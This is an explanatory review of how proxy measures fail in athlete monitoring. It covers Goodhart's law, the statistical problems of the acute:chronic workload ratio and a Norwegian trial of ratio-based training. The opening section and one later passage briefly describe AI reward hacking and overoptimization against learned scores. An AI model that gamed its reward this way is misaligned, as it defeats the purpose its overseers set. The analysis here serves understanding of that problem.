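# Optimizing Measured Targets in Athlete Monitoring: Failures, Disputes and Lessons for AI Reward Design

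## Measured quantities, real goals and how the two can diverge

Athlete monitoring is the repeated measurement of how much athletes train and how they respond to it. Coaches, sports scientists and team doctors use the measurements to decide who trains, how hard, and who competes. They want wins, fast times and long careers without serious injury, but those results come late and have many causes, so staff rely on quantities they can check every morning. The result people want is the target, and the quantity they measure in its place is the proxy. Designers of AI systems face a similar gap because they train systems on scores that stand in for what they want, and a system sometimes earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This is called reward hacking.

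### What clubs measure

Sports scientists divide training load, the amount of training an athlete does, into external and internal load. External load is the work done, such as distance, speed, jumps and weight lifted. Outdoor teams measure much of it with GPS units that players wear, and motion sensors in the same devices can count tackles, collisions and changes of direction, according to Coutts, Crowcroft and Kempton (2022), in *Developing athlete monitoring systems*. Internal load is the athlete's response to that work, measured by heart rate or felt effort. If two midfielders each run nine kilometres, the less fit one will usually have the higher internal load.

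Session RPE (rating of perceived exertion) is a cheap and popular way to measure how hard a training session feels. Soon after training, the athlete rates the whole session from 0 (rest) to 10 (maximal), and staff multiply the rating by the session's length in minutes. *Session-RPE Method for Training Load Monitoring* (Haddad, Stylianides and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an 87-minute session rated 4, "somewhat hard", which scores 87 × 4 = 348 arbitrary units. A 58-minute session rated 6 also scores 348, but the two sessions may not affect a hamstring in the same way.

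Haddad and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of session RPE and judged it valid and reliable across many sports. But most of the studies compared it with formulas based on heart rate, and agreement varied a lot. The correlation was 0.75 over 2,400 individual sessions in rugby, but only 0.20 and 0.14 (neither statistically significant) in a study of intermittent taekwondo training. These comparisons test one proxy against another, so they don't show that a coach who uses session RPE to guide training wins more matches or prevents more injuries.

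Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between heartbeats, which staff use as a sign of recovery. In *Monitoring Training Effects in Athletes*, Rebelo, Bishop and colleagues (2026) warn that HRV varies considerably from day to day, and they prefer weekly averages of at least three or four readings. Clubs also track body composition, the shares of fat and muscle. *Does Preseason Training Load Shape Body Composition?* followed it alongside external load and session RPE in semi-professional footballers. In baseball, tracking systems record the speed, spin and movement of each pitch, which people in the sport collectively call "stuff".

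Even injury counts, which look like the target itself, depend on how injury is defined. The minimum is to record time-loss injuries, which keep a player out of practice or competition, so a player who trains through a sore tendon all season is not counted. Henze, Burger and colleagues (2025) note in *Athlete monitoring in handball (ATHMON HB)* that Germany's accident insurer for professional team sport also counts injuries that only cost money to treat, but excludes chronic damage that no accident caused.

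### What they want instead

Henze's team surveyed 104 professional handball teams in Germany and Switzerland, and 36 answered, probably those keener on monitoring. Of the 19 that monitored players beyond recording injuries, 68 percent ranked preventing health problems as their main purpose, and 58 percent ranked performance second.

There is less evidence that monitoring reduces injuries or improves performance than its popularity suggests. Rebelo and colleagues, who favour monitoring, concede that there is little direct experimental evidence that monitoring alone improves performance. In a 2022 article in The Conversation, the co-chairs of an Australian Academy of Science working group wrote that the data clubs can collect is "almost always a second-order proxy of what we actually need" to understand injury and performance. For example, distance run is a proxy for muscle work, which is itself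 a proxy for what happens inside the tissue that tears.

People may disagree about the goal itself. Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that when people's goals conflict, there may be no metric that fits all of them. For example, a club may want to get as much as it can from a player over a two-year contract, while the player may want to walk without pain at fifty.

Researchers who test whether a proxy tracks injury often report an odds ratio or a c-statistic, but one implies little about the other. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a player with a 10 percent chance of injury has odds of 0.11. An odds ratio is how many times higher the odds are when a predictor rises by one unit, or when a player fails a test instead of passing it. The c-statistic is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen injured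 player as higher risk than a randomly chosen uninjured one, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. Suppose half a squad fails a screening test, and those who fail have an 18 percent chance of injury against 10 percent for the rest. Their odds are 0.22 and 0.11, so the odds ratio is 2, which sounds useful, but the c-statistic is 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

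### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, proposed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, a point that later users tend to drop.

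The best-known version of Goodhart's law is a paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, traces it to a remark about examination performance. Strathern's "target" is the number people aim at, which is the proxy, so her sentence means that a proxy loses its value as a proxy once people start optimizing for it. Optimization pressure is how hard they optimize for it.

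In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They admit that these categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, but the scheme is still useful because the mechanisms do different amounts of damage.

Regressional failure needs nothing more than imperfect measurement. A club invites trialists, puts them all through one fitness test and signs whoever scores best. The winner is probably fit and probably had a good day too, so the club should expect somewhat less than it saw. How much less follows from a short formula. Let the proxy *P* equal the target *T* plus noise *Z*, with *T* and *Z* independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. Then the expected target, given a score of *p*, is

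E[*T* | *P* = *p*] = *p* × Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*Z*))

The fraction is the slope of the best line for predicting *T* from *P*. Its numerator is the covariance of *T* and *P*, which equals Var(*T*) because the noise is independent of *T*, and its denominator is the variance of *P*.

Suppose true fitness among the trialists has a standard deviation of 4 points and the test's noise has a standard deviation of 2. The variances are 16 and 4, so true fitness accounts for 16/20 = 0.8 of the variance in scores, and a trialist who scores 10 points above average has an expected true fitness 8 points above average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 instead, the fraction drops to 0.5, and the same score gives an expected true fitness only 5 points above average.

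More pressure, in this example, means testing more trialists. With the better of the two tests, the averages work out like this (all in points above the average trialist):

| Trialists tested | Best test score | True fitness of the trialist with that score | True fitness of the fittest trialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 11.6 | 13.0 |

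The gap between score and truth doubles, from 1.4 to 2.9 points, and the club sometimes misses the fittest trialist, but it keeps signing fitter players. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply the same formula to AI systems optimized against a learned score. They conclude that if this kind of noise is the only problem, the target always rises with the proxy. In their experiments the target rose and then fell, so they inferred that another kind of noise or another mechanism was also involved. AI researchers call the falling stretch overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

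*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the essay in which Garrabrant first set out the four types, argues that the regressional case should not be named after Goodhart. The objection seems right in one respect, since the relationship does not collapse when the club selects people, and the slope stays at 0.8. The correlation does weaken within the selected group, however. Manheim's example is height, which correlates with basketball skill in general, although among the tallest people the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest.

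All of this assumes that very large errors are rare, as they are under a normal distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews what happens when the error has a "heavy tail", meaning that very large errors are less rare. If the target's tail is heavier than the error's, optimizing the proxy remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, error accounts for more of the most extreme scores, and optimizing the proxy becomes useless and can then turn harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and target are independent. In one of its constructions, large errors occur with low values of the target, so the highest proxy score comes with the worst outcome. This could plausibly happen in sport, where the players in the worst shape may have the most to gain from a flattering score.

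Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose a rowing coach has records of athletes who train between 8 and 14 hours a week, and within that range more hours go with faster times. The coach then prescribes 30 hours, far more than anyone in the records trained. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can fail. The relationship between hours and times may have been curved all along, but too slightly for anyone to notice between 8 and 14 hours. Or a different process may take over past some point, for example when the rowers stop recovering between sessions.

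In the causal case, changing the proxy does not change the target. Suppose a basketball club notices that the players who attend the most gym sessions miss the fewest games. Healthy knees explain both, since they let a player train and play more often. If the club makes every session compulsory, attendance rises to 100 percent but sore knees don't improve. The club also loses missed sessions as an early sign that a player is in pain.

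Adversarial failure requires a second party with goals of its own. For example, a coach might pick the team partly from a morning questionnaire on fatigue, and players who want to play might tick "fresh" even when they are tired. If the club also paid a bonus for good answers, Manheim and Garrabrant would call the result a cobra effect, after the story (possibly a legend) of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people in India to breed them. The questionnaire example is hypothetical, but Rebelo and colleagues cite qualitative research in which elite athletes described under-reporting fatigue or soreness when they feared for their selection.

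### Two failures that are not strictly Goodhart's law

Some measures used in sport are invalid proxies, meaning they did not track the target even before anyone optimized them. On Steele's reading, Goodhart's law does not cover these cases, because the regularity was spurious from the start. Coutts and colleagues put the acute:chronic workload ratio (the last week's training load divided by the average weekly load of about the last four weeks) in this category, calling its association with injury a statistical artefact. People adopt such measures for ordinary reasons, such as ease of measurement, though Manheim observes that what is easy to measure is rarely the same as what is important. Optimizing an invalid proxy less aggressively does not fix it, so the club has to drop it.

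The other failure is a valid proxy that omits a harm. Suppose a figure skater's marks rise with the difficulty of the jumps. Harder jumps do earn more, this season and next, but each one also loads the landing hip, which appears on no score sheet. If difficulty *d* brings 10*d* in results and does *d*² in damage, the skater's real gain is 10*d* − *d*², which peaks at *d* = 5, returns to zero at *d* = 10 and is negative after that. A coach who watches only the marks sees steady improvement throughout. Measuring difficulty better would not help, because the coach already measures it perfectly. This could be classed as an extremal failure, and Manheim and Garrabrant do mention goals with several causes of which the metric captures only some. But the remedy is different enough to treat it separately, because someone has to include the damage to the hip in the assessment. Manheim would ask of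 any new metric whether the behaviour it encourages will "impose costs elsewhere in the system".

### Four questions for every case

From outside, these failures can look alike: a club trusted a number and the season went badly. Four questions help to separate them.

- What was the proxy?
- What was the target, and whose target was it?
- Who pushed on the proxy, and how hard? A physiotherapist who glances at a chart exerts less pressure than a league that pays for the number.
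- What happened to the target, and how strong is the evidence?

Studies that address the last question vary widely in strength. A randomized trial assigns athletes by chance to train by the number or not, so a clear difference in outcomes probably comes from using it. A cohort study follows athletes without assigning their training, so its results may reflect fitter players both running more and getting hurt less. Interviews can reveal pressure and concealment that datasets miss, but they are a poor guide to how common either is. The result matters as much as the design, since harm to performance, harm to health and lack of benefit are separate findings. A finding of no benefit is easy to over-read, because a trial with twenty athletes in each arm can miss a modest real benefit.

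## The acute:chronic workload ratio and its statistical flaws

The acute:chronic workload ratio divides the past week's training load (the acute load) by the four-week average (the chronic load). A ratio of 1 means an ordinary week, and a ratio of 2 means twice as much training as usual. The ratio is based on the plausible idea that sudden jumps in training cause injuries. The dispute is mostly about whether it adds anything to what a coach already knows.

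### How the ratio arose and spread

The ratio is based on a model of training that Banister and colleagues published in 1975. In that model, every session adds to both an athlete's fitness and fatigue, and performance depends on the difference between the two. Zouhal, Boullosa and colleagues (2021), in *Acute: Chronic Workload Ratio*, describe how the ratio uses last week's load to represent fatigue and the longer average to represent fitness. However, it divides the two instead of taking their difference. Impellizzeri, Woodcock and colleagues (2020), in *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play in the Acute to Chronic Workload Ratio?*, found no reason for this change. It matters because 500 extra units of load change the difference by the same amount for everybody, but change the ratio twice as much for a player who averages 1,000 units a week as for one who averages 2,000.

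Billy Hulin, Tim Gabbett and other sports scientists in Australia first tried the ratio on cricket fast bowlers and found that their injury risk was about three times as high when they bowled double their usual load. Their next study, *The acute:chronic workload ratio predicts injury* (Hulin et al., 2015), followed 53 players at one elite rugby league club over two seasons. GPS units measured the distance each player covered in field training and matches, and the club's senior physiotherapist recorded 205 injuries that made a player miss training or match time. The researchers sorted the player-weeks into seven bands by ratio and calculated how often players got injured in each.

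| Ratio that week | Players injured that week (percent, with 90% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | 2.4 ± 2.8 |
| 0.31 to 0.66 | 5.0 ± 2.5 |
| 0.67 to 1.02 | 10.2 ± 1.9 |
| 1.03 to 1.38 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 1.39 to 1.74 | 10.9 ± 3.6 |
| 1.75 to 2.10 | 8.3 ± 7.6 |
| 2.11 or more | 16.7 ± 14.4 |

The top band looks alarming, but its interval runs from about 2 percent to 31 percent, which is about the width that three injuries in 18 player-weeks would produce. Below the top band, the risk goes up and down without much pattern. The two lowest bands have the lowest risk, perhaps because players who hardly trained had little opportunity to get hurt. Hulin and colleagues also removed 86 of their 2,292 player-weeks before analysing the ratio. Chronic loads in those weeks were so low that a little extra running would produce an enormous ratio.

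In 2016 Gabbett built a general theory on this work and called it the training-injury prevention paradox. He argued that hard training develops the physical capacity that protects players, and that the danger comes from reaching high loads too quickly. He advised keeping the ratio in a "sweet spot" between 0.8 and 1.3 and treating 1.5 and above as dangerous. Coaches liked this. Jason Tee, a former coach who reviewed the episode in Sports Injury Bulletin, explains that earlier research had made medical staff the "training-load police", who always advised doing less. With the ratio, they could agree to heavy training as long as players built up to it. By the time Tee wrote, during the return to sport after lockdown, the 2016 paper had 755 citations.

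The International Olympic Committee (IOC) adopted the idea almost at once. It convened an expert group in November 2015, a month after the rugby league study appeared online, and Gabbett was one of 18 people who wrote the resulting statement. That statement, *How much is too much* (Soligard, Schwellnus et al., 2016), describes the model as validated with data from Australian football, cricket and rugby league. It advises athletes to limit weekly increases in load to under 10 percent, or to keep the ratio between 0.8 and 1.3. It also cautions that most of the underlying studies are observational and may not rule out confounding. This caution, and its warning that nobody has validated a single marker of when an athlete has stopped coping with training, seem to have spread less widely than the recommended range.

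Impellizzeri and colleagues found the ratio in national athlete management systems and in commercial software, whose makers assumed that it relates to injury. Tee describes how sports scientists and clinicians around the world measured every athlete's load daily to keep it inside the sweet spot. Staff were under considerable pressure to do so. Gabbett (2020), in *Debunking the myths about training load, injury and performance*, notes that people commonly judge sports medicine staff by the number of injuries on their roster. A daily number with a safe range at least gives them something they can manage.

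### Coupled and uncoupled ratios

The usual calculation is "coupled", which means that last week's load appears both above and below the line. Let *A* be last week's load and *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃ the loads of the three weeks before it. Then

coupled ratio = *A* / [(*A* + *W*₁ + *W*₂ + *W*₃) / 4]

uncoupled ratio = *A* / [(*W*₁ + *W*₂ + *W*₃) / 3]

An athlete who trains at 1,000 units a week for three weeks and then at 1,500 in the fourth has a four-week average of 1,125, so the coupled ratio is 1,500 / 1,125 = 1.33. The average of the three earlier weeks is 1,000, so the uncoupled ratio is 1.5. The same athlete is therefore just outside the sweet spot by the coupled ratio and on the edge of the danger zone by the uncoupled one.

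A short formula converts one version into the other. Write *u* for the uncoupled ratio and *P* for the average of the three earlier weeks, so that *A* = *uP*. The four weeks then add up to *uP* + 3*P*, their average is *P*(*u* + 3)/4, and

coupled ratio = *uP* / [*P*(*u* + 3)/4] = 4*u* / (3 + *u*)

This expression stays below 4 however large *u* becomes. The coupled ratio equals 4 only when the athlete did nothing in the three earlier weeks, and then any activity scores 4, whether it is a ten-minute jog or a marathon. For less extreme weeks, real data follow the formula closely. *Wearable Devices and Digital Biomarkers for Optimizing Training Tolerances and Athlete Performance* (2024) reports that the attacking midfielders on a US college soccer team had an uncoupled ratio of 1.68 and a coupled ratio of 1.43 in their hardest week. The formula predicts a coupled ratio of 1.44.

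Because coupling compresses high values, the thresholds are more permissive than they look. Solving the formula for the uncoupled ratio gives *u* = 3*c* / (4 − *c*), where *c* is the coupled ratio. A coupled ratio of 1.3 therefore allows a week 44 percent above the average of the previous three, and a ratio of 1.5 allows one 80 percent above it. This makes the IOC group's advice inconsistent. After three weeks at 1,000 units, the 10 percent rule allows 1,100 units in the fourth week, while a ratio of 1.3 allows about 1,440.

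Lorenzo Lolli, then at Teesside University, and his colleagues objected that coupling also creates a spurious correlation between acute and chronic load. They simulated 1,000 athletes whose weekly loads were unrelated to one another and still found a correlation of 0.52. A correlation near 0.5 is expected. If every week has the same variance σ² and the weeks are independent, the covariance of one week with a four-week average that contains it is σ²/4. The standard deviation of the average is σ/2, so the correlation is (σ²/4) / (σ × σ/2) = 0.5. Windt and Gabbett accepted the point in *Is it all for naught* (2018).

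Defenders of the ratio disputed the importance of mathematical coupling. Coyne and colleagues, in *Does mathematical coupling matter to the acute to chronic workload ratio*, calculated the coupled and uncoupled ratios from real training records. The differences were almost all trivial, and the two ratios correlated at between 0.88 and 0.99. According to *A comment on "Does mathematical coupling matter to the acute to chronic workload ratio?"*, the records came from only 17 basketball players and 28 weightlifters. Gabbett, Hulin and colleagues (2019), in *To couple or not to couple*, compared the two ratios in 28 elite fast bowlers.

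For predicting injury, the defenders appear to be right that coupling hardly matters. The coupled ratio equals 4*u* / (3 + *u*), where *u* is the uncoupled ratio. This expression always rises with *u*, so both versions put any set of player-weeks in the same order of risk. The c-statistic depends only on that order, so it is the same for both. Uncoupling changes the thresholds and the size of the odds ratios, but it can't make the ratio better at identifying the players who get hurt, so it doesn't answer the more serious objections.

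Another complaint was that a simple average counts a session from 27 days ago as much as yesterday's. Some researchers proposed giving sessions less weight the older they are. Tee thinks this version is better but harder to use, and Impellizzeri and colleagues reply that it is still a ratio and still has the problems of a ratio.

### Why dividing by chronic load may not normalize anything

People divide one quantity by another to remove the influence of the second, as when a doctor divides a drug dose by body weight. In *The acute-to-chronic workload ratio*, Lolli, Batterham and colleagues ask whether this ratio is "an inaccurate scaling index for an unnecessary normalisation process". Division works as a correction only if the numerator rises in proportion to the denominator, so a player with twice the chronic load would have to do, on average, twice the acute load. The correction must also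 work equally well for every player across the range. If acute load has no real relation to the load of earlier weeks, there is nothing to correct for, and dividing only adds the variation in chronic load.

In an invented example, a player's typical weekly load is 900 units plus 0.4 times their chronic load. A player with a chronic load of 1,000 typically does 1,300 units, a ratio of 1.3. A player with a chronic load of 2,000 typically does 1,700, a ratio of 0.85. Both are having a normal week, but the lighter trainer is at the top of the sweet spot and the heavier trainer is near the bottom. Typical weekly load rises with chronic load but the ratio falls, so dividing by chronic load has reversed its influence instead of removing it.

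In real squads, the relationship between acute and chronic load seems to lie somewhere between proportional and unrelated. In the records that Coyne and colleagues used, acute load correlated with the load of earlier weeks at only 0.17 to 0.53. In the Serie A data that Impellizzeri and colleagues analysed, 282 player-weeks fell in the highest of four ratio bands, and 210 of those came from the half of the data with lower chronic loads. Fifteen of them were among the lightest quarter of all weeks in the dataset. So a club that acts on high ratios will mostly be acting on players who have recently trained little, sometimes in weeks when they are still training little. A defender of the ratio could answer that underprepared players are the ones at risk of injury, which the same data can test.

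### Replacing the denominator with a constant, then with random numbers

The data came from 34 players at one professional Italian club over three seasons, 2013/14 to 2015/16. An earlier study led by Fanchini, who also co-authored the critique, had used the same data to report an association between the ratio and injury. After removing player-weeks with missing loads, measured by session RPE, Impellizzeri and colleagues had 1,919 player-weeks and 70 non-contact injuries that made players miss matches or training, so an injury followed about 3.6 percent of the weeks. They kept the earlier study's method, a logistic regression that accounts for repeated measurements of the same player, to show what it does with a ratio.

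With each player's real four-week average as the denominator, the odds ratio was 2.45 (95% interval 1.28 to 4.71). The ratio's reputation rests on results like this. The denominator was then replaced with a number that contained no information about the player. If chronic load represents how well prepared a player is, the association should have disappeared.

| Acute load divided by | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
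|---|---|---|
| The player's real four-week average | 2.45 | 1.28 to 4.71 |
| 500 for everyone | 1.25 | 1.03 to 1.52 |
| 1,000 for everyone | 1.56 | 1.05 to 2.30 |
| 1,510 for everyone (the squad's mean chronic load) | 1.95 | 1.08 to 3.52 |
| 2,000 for everyone | 2.42 | 1.10 to 5.30 |
| 2,500 for everyone | 3.02 | 1.13 to 8.03 |

Dividing by 1,510 gave an odds ratio not far below the real one, and dividing by 2,500 gave a larger one. The explanation is that an odds ratio describes the effect of a one-unit rise in the predictor, and the constant decides how big a unit is. In the model, the logarithm of the odds of injury rises by a fixed amount for each unit of session RPE, about 0.00044 in these data. If the analyst divides every load by *k*, one unit of the new predictor is worth *k* units of load, and the odds ratio becomes

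e^(0.00044 × *k*)

With *k* = 500, the odds ratio compares two weeks that differ by 500 units, about one long session. With *k* = 2,500, the weeks differ by 2,500 units, most of the range between the lightest week in the data (120) and the heaviest (3,097). The odds ratio therefore rises from 1.25 to 3.02, even though the training and injury data are the same. The p-value is 0.027 in all five cases. The c-statistic doesn't change either, because dividing every load by the same number preserves their order.

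A one-unit rise in the real ratio is also an unrealistic step, since half of the player-weeks had ratios between 0.87 and 1.17 and a move from 1 to 2 was rare. It's fairer to compare the predictors over one standard deviation, a typical difference between weeks. The published coefficients then give odds ratios of about 1.27 for the ratio and about 1.22 for acute load alone, so most of the ratio's apparent advantage disappears. The choice of unit also matters when Impellizzeri and colleagues call the effect of acute load negligible because its odds ratio lies between 1.000 and 1.001. That figure is for one unit of load, which is a single minute of training rated 1 out of 10. Over an average week's load, the same association gives an odds ratio of 1.95.

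The researchers next replaced the real chronic loads with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, so each player's acute load was divided by a number unrelated to that player's own chronic load. Over 25 draws the odds ratios ranged from 1.16 to 2.07, with a mean of 1.53. When they halved the spread of the random numbers, the mean rose to 1.89, close to the figure for a constant denominator, as expected when the random numbers are nearly constant. When they increased the spread by half, the odds ratios fell to between 0.89 and 1.31, because the added noise obscured the signal in the numerator.

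The real ratio would probably not be very useful to a club. Its c-statistic was 0.574, against 0.544 for acute load alone and 0.5 for guessing. The first two figures are probably too high, since the researchers tested the model on the data they had fitted it to. The model assigned an average risk of 3.9 percent to weeks that preceded an injury, compared with the 3.6 percent that anyone could assign to every week without measuring anything. The average ratio was 1.085 before an injury and 1.014 otherwise, both well inside the sweet spot.

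Some earlier studies split players by chronic load, found a stronger link between the ratio and injury among those with low chronic loads, and concluded that a high chronic load protects against injury. The Serie A data show the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 3.58 (1.72 to 7.46) in the lower half and 1.41 (0.30 to 6.54) in the upper half. But dividing by 1,510 instead of by chronic load gives similar odds ratios, 2.90 and 1.37, so the pattern doesn't depend on the real denominator. With only 36 injuries in one half and 34 in the other, the difference between the halves may also be due to chance.

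Impellizzeri and colleagues go further than their data allow when they conclude that the results disprove the theory behind the ratio. The real denominator gave a slightly higher odds ratio than any of the 25 random denominators with matching spread, although part of that comes from the way a coupled average shrinks the ratio's variation. Another of their models uses the logarithms of acute and chronic load as separate predictors. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so if the ratio drove injury, the two coefficients should be about equal in size and opposite in sign. They were 1.16 and −1.01. But the odds ratio for chronic load was 0.36, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.67, so the data fit strong protection and no protection about equally well. Seventy injuries at one club can't settle whether being used to hard training protects players. They do show that this ratio separates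 injured from uninjured players too weakly to guide decisions about individuals. The rescaling problem follows from algebra, so it applies to every study that reports an odds ratio per unit of the ratio.

In the same data, shortening the chronic window from four weeks to three and then two raised the odds ratio from 2.45 to 3.07 and then 3.23. Impellizzeri and colleagues warn that researchers who search for the best time window may only be optimizing the artefact, and they recommend testing candidate windows on data held back from the search. The odds ratio had become a proxy for usefulness, and analysts could raise it without improving their predictions.

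### The defenders' reply

The first of Gabbett's five myths about training load is that load explains all injuries. He calls that view myopic and stresses that injury has many causes. Proponents of the ratio had already written that 1.5 is not a strict cutoff and that nobody should read the ratio in isolation. In this view, the ratio is one planning aid, to be considered with a player's age, injury history, strength and how the player feels. Gabbett also blames poor results partly on practitioners, whose beliefs and limited expertise make it harder for them to apply the evidence.

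*More than a Metric*, an editorial by practitioners from several sports, takes a similar line. It acknowledges that no single measure shows an athlete's risk of injury, but recommends using load data for planning, as people use hurricane forecasts they know to be imperfect. Zouhal and colleagues introduced a collection of seven articles and concluded that practitioners should not abandon the ratio, though the findings were mixed. One article followed 15 professional footballers and found no relation between spikes in the ratio and later injury. Another, on elite footballers and pentathletes, found associations with injury but no sign that the range from 0.8 to 1.3 was safer. A third, on under-18 footballers, judged the ratio easy to use and helpful.

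The reply does answer one complaint. In the SimpliFaster interview *Navigating Through the Right Sport Science with Franco Impellizzeri*, Impellizzeri objected that a few metrics cannot capture something as complex as injury, and Gabbett agrees. In fairness, clubs that treated a ratio of 1.5 as a hard limit also went beyond what the ratio's inventors came to recommend, although publishing a safe range tends to encourage that use.

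Gabbett's list of myths doesn't answer the random-denominator test, and could hardly have done so, since Barça Innovation Hub (2021), the innovation arm of FC Barcelona, dates the list to 2018, before the test appeared. The more basic problem is that the ratio still has to contribute something, even as one aid among several. Anyone who can calculate it already knows the player's load for the past week and the past month. The ratio adds only the division, which critics have shown to be unjustified, so a club could track both loads without it and lose almost nothing.

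Impellizzeri similarly argued in the SimpliFaster interview that once defenders interpret the ratio loosely enough, their advice amounts to increasing training gradually, which coaches already knew as the principle of progression. He also accused researchers of cherry-picking results. Some studies that linked a high ratio for total distance to injury also found that doubling or even tripling the load for high-speed running was unrelated to injury or associated with fewer injuries. He said researchers never discuss those findings.

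Even if the ratio predicted injury fairly well, lowering a player's ratio would not necessarily lower the player's risk, because whatever raised the ratio, such as a return from illness or a crowded fixture list, might be causing injuries by another route. *Training Load and Its Role in Injury Prevention, Part 2* (2020) argues that the research as a whole lacks a causal framework, so it cannot show how to use acute load, chronic load or their ratio to reduce injuries. Showing that requires an experiment that changes training, and researchers have since run one.

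In the terms used earlier, the ratio looks much more like an invalid proxy than a good measure that clubs ruined by chasing it. Its weakness was present in the first datasets, before the software and the daily dashboards. The ratio also stayed in use after the critique was published. *A new conceptual framework for managing hamstring injury risk in soccer* (2025) still repeats the advice to keep it moderate, and *Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports* (2026), a meta-analysis, describes it as widely used despite inconsistent evidence. In handball, *Data-Driven External-Load Analytics* (2026) treats a ratio of 1.30 or more as a "clinically meaningful risk flag". It leaves the current week out of the chronic load, so after a run of steady weeks its 1.30 corresponds to about 1.21 on the coupled scale, which is inside the original sweet spot. Its statistical models use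 the previous week's share of hard sessions to predict spikes in the ratio itself.

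## What happened when training was planned by the workload ratio

In 2018, coaches of Norwegian youth football teams planned a season's training around the ratio, while coaches of similar teams kept to their usual training. *Does load management using the acute:chronic workload ratio prevent health problems?* (Dalen-Lorentsen, Bjørneboe and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first randomized trial of individual load management in any sport.

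### The Norwegian trial

The study included 482 players from 34 elite under-19 teams, 16 female and 18 male. The researchers randomly assigned whole teams, 18 to training planned by the workload ratio and 16 to their normal training. This method, called cluster randomization, keeps teammates in the same group, so players can't copy the other group's training from a teammate.

In the ratio group, players reported the length and effort of every session and match by phone, which gave their session RPE. Every Sunday evening the coach entered a plan for the coming week. Commercial software used each player's planned load and their load over the previous 21 days to calculate the coupled ratio the player would reach. The software suggested cutting the load if the ratio was above 1.5 and raising it if the ratio was below 0.8.

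In the last week of each month, players in both groups answered a questionnaire about the previous seven days. The researchers asked them to report every complaint, whether illness or injury, even if they had trained through it. The trial could therefore record problems such as a sore tendon, which a count of time-loss injuries misses. Coaches could not see the answers, so players had one less reason to hide a problem.

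| Outcome | Ratio teams | Control teams | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any health problem | 65.7% | 63.8% | 1.8 (−4.1 to 7.7) | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.12) |
| Substantial health problem | 31.1% | 35.3% | −4.1 (−9.9 to 1.6) | 0.88 (0.72 to 1.06) |

The relative risk is the risk in the ratio teams divided by the risk in the control teams, so 1 means no difference. For health problems of any kind, the estimate is almost exactly 1, and the interval excludes a reduction of more than 9 percent. For substantial problems, defined as those that reduced a player's training or performance at least moderately, the estimate favours the ratio, but the interval runs from 28 percent fewer problems to 6 percent more. The trial therefore does not rule out a worthwhile effect on the problems that matter most.

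The trial also analysed only 394 players, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 760 to detect a 40 percent reduction. Their entry in the ISRCTN registry, *Training load management to reduce injuries in elite youth football* (2018), listed time-loss injuries as the secondary outcome, but the paper reports substantial health problems instead. Both published outcomes combine injury with illness. If training load has little effect on illness, combining them would hide some of any real effect on injuries.

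### Compliance, missing data and one rule for everyone

Defenders of the ratio can reply that many teams did not really follow it. Of the 11 coaches who finished the season in the ratio group, eight answered a question about this, and five of them said they had planned with the software every week. A follow-up survey, *Facilitators and barriers for implementation of a load management intervention in football*, puts players' reported compliance at 63 percent and gives the same figure for the coaches, which matches the five out of eight.

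Poor compliance dilutes an effect, but there is a limit to how much it can explain. The most favourable figure in the interval for all health problems is a 9 percent reduction. If the benefit grows in proportion to compliance, which is a crude assumption, dividing 9 by the compliance rate of 0.63 gives about 14 percent, so perfect compliance would probably have prevented no more than one health problem in seven. The teams were also volunteers with free software and monthly encouraging emails, and a club that buys the same system may well follow it less closely. The researchers describe the compliance as comparable to that in trials of other preventive measures.

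Missing data may have done more damage. Players answered the questionnaire after 15,253 of 25,004 planned sessions, or 61 percent (the paper gives an overall response of 74 percent). The software recorded a load of zero for each missing answer. Suppose a player trains steadily at 1,500 units a week but reports only half of it. With three recorded weeks at 750 and a planned week at 1,500, the software calculates a ratio of 1,500 / 937.5 = 1.6. It then advises the coach to cut the player's training, although the load has not changed. Any club that calculates the ratio from self-reports faces the same problem, so in one sense the trial tested the method as clubs would use it.

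Teams also dropped out unevenly. Seven left the ratio group just after the draw, four because they wanted to be in the control group, while two left the control group because they wanted to use the ratio. The response rate for the health questionnaire was 62 percent in the ratio group and 76 percent in the control group. If players who felt fine were the most likely to stop answering, the ratio group would look less healthy than it was. The opposite bias is also possible, and the data can't show which occurred.

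The other common objection is that the trial applied one range, 0.8 to 1.5, to everybody. Dalen-Lorentsen and colleagues accept this. They chose a single range because the literature of the time recommended similar thresholds for all players and methods for setting individual thresholds were still only ideas. The objection leaves open the possibility that a future personalized ratio would work, but it does little to defend the fixed range that the IOC group had recommended and software companies had built into their products.

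The trial compared the ratio with ordinary coaching judgment. The control coaches worked at a high level and presumably built up training gradually, so the trial doesn't show whether the ratio would help players whose coach ignored load altogether. The control teams also recorded no loads, so nobody knows whether the two groups' ratios differed much.

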